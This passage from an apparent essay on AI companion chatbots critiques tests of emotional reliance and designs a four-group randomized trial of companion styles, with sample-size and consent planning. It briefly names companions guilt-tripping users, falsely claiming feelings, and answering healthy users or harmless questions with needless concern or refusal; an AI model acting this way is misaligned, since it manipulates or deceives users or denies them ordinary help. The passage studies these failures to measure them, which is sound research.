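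The system caught parasocial conversations after an average of 2.2 messages. That is fast, but two messages are hardly enough to establish what kind of relationship someone has with a chatbot. It flagged one conversation on the opening message alone, where the user said that the media lies and that the chatbot was now the only source they trusted. A good reply might have gently challenged this, whereas ending the conversation could have confirmed the user's view. Rath and colleagues did not test what happens after a flag, and they call for trials with real users. Their method also processes about ten times as much text as an ordinary chatbot.

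### What compliance scores leave out

A compliance score measures how often a model follows its developer's policy. If the policy is wrong, a higher score means the model repeats the policy's mistake more reliably. OpenAI's sample reply to someone who prefers AI to people lists the advantages of human company before asking why the user feels that way. A model that always answered like this would presumably do well on OpenAI's test, even if many users found the replies preachy and stopped mentioning the subject.

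Most of these tests also check mainly whether a companion is too close to the user, and seldom whether it is too distant. In other areas, developers test for both kinds of error. Anthropic, for example, reports how often Claude refuses harmless questions about self-harm. A fair test of reliance would include many affectionate messages from people who are doing well, such as Maya after her karaoke party, and would mark a model down for answering them with concern.

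Grading individual conversations also misses patterns that build up across them. A companion could ask about Maya's cousin every evening for a month, and each question might pass. It could also get perfect grades while she stops going out, because a grader sees only the transcript and most of her life happens elsewhere. To learn whether a companion is good for people, researchers have to ask them about their lives.

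### A trial that would compare the three stances

In such a trial, chance would decide how each person's companion behaves. Since a companion can both encourage human ties and decline romance, four groups would be more informative than three:

| | Leaves it to the user to bring up other people | Sometimes asks about other people and offers help |
|---|---|---|
| Plays a romantic partner if the user asks | Serving | Encouraging |
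| Stays warm but declines romance | Limiting | Encouraging and limiting |

All four companions would use the same model and memory and respond to danger in the same way. None would make users feel guilty for leaving or state as fact that they have feelings, because no trial is needed to establish whether deceiving people is acceptable. The serving companion would match the user's warmth without trying to increase it, unlike the warmest models in the steering-vector trial. Researchers could confirm that the companions behave differently by running tests like INTIMA before the trial and checking a sample of conversations during it.

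The participants should be adults who have just chosen to install a companion app. Unlike many paid volunteers, they want a companion, and researchers wouldn't have to take away an existing relationship. The trial should recruit extra participants who live alone, are housebound or have few friends, because an average over all users could hide a large benefit or harm to them.

Six months would be a reasonable length for a test, since Maya's habit took about that long to develop, with another check six months later. Four weeks is too short to tell whether growing attachment eventually affects the rest of someone's life.

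The two main outcomes should be loneliness and time spent with other people. Researchers would also record sleep, missed work, distress when the service is down, and whether participants still confide in another person. At the start, participants would write down what they wanted from the companion. At the end, they would say whether they got it and whether they would choose the same companion again. Time spent in the app is worth recording but shouldn't count as success.

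The researchers, not the companion, should collect these answers, because someone whose companion keeps asking about friends may exaggerate how often they see them. With the participant's permission, a friend or relative could give a second account, though the most isolated people may have nobody to suggest.

The trial would have to be large. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the experiment where people gave up AI for two weeks. Changing how a companion talks may well have a smaller effect than removing it, but 0.10 is a practical target. An 80% chance of detecting a difference that size requires 1,568 people on each side of the comparison, or about 3,100 in all, by the same formula that gave a smallest detectable difference of about 0.45 for the word-game experiment. The four-group design helps because everyone counts in both main comparisons, encouragement against none and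 romance against none. If a quarter of participants dropped out, the researchers would need to recruit about 4,200. A direct comparison between two of the four groups, such as serving and limiting, would have about 780 people in each and could reliably detect only differences of about 0.14 or more.

Researchers need to keep people who quit in the analysis. If the limiting companion drove its loneliest users to another app, the remaining users would look healthier, and the researchers could mistake this for a benefit. They should keep surveying everyone and ask which other companions people have started using.

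Consent is harder than in most trials because the companion may change what participants want. Before joining, participants should know that their companion might ask about their friends or decline romance, and that researchers don't yet know which approach is best. They should be able to leave at any time and take their chats with them. Researchers should ask for consent again after one and three months, because someone who agreed in the first week couldn't know how attached they would become. An independent panel should be able to end the trial for any group that is clearly doing worse.

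The encouraging companion would still have to stop asking about someone if the user requested it, even though this would make the groups less different. Otherwise, the study would be testing the effects of nagging.

When the trial ends, participants should be able to keep their companion as it is or choose one of the other styles. The researchers would also learn from these choices, especially if many people in the serving group asked for more encouragement, or people in the limiting group still wanted a romantic partner after six months without one. If the researchers can't keep the service running, they should say so before anyone signs up.
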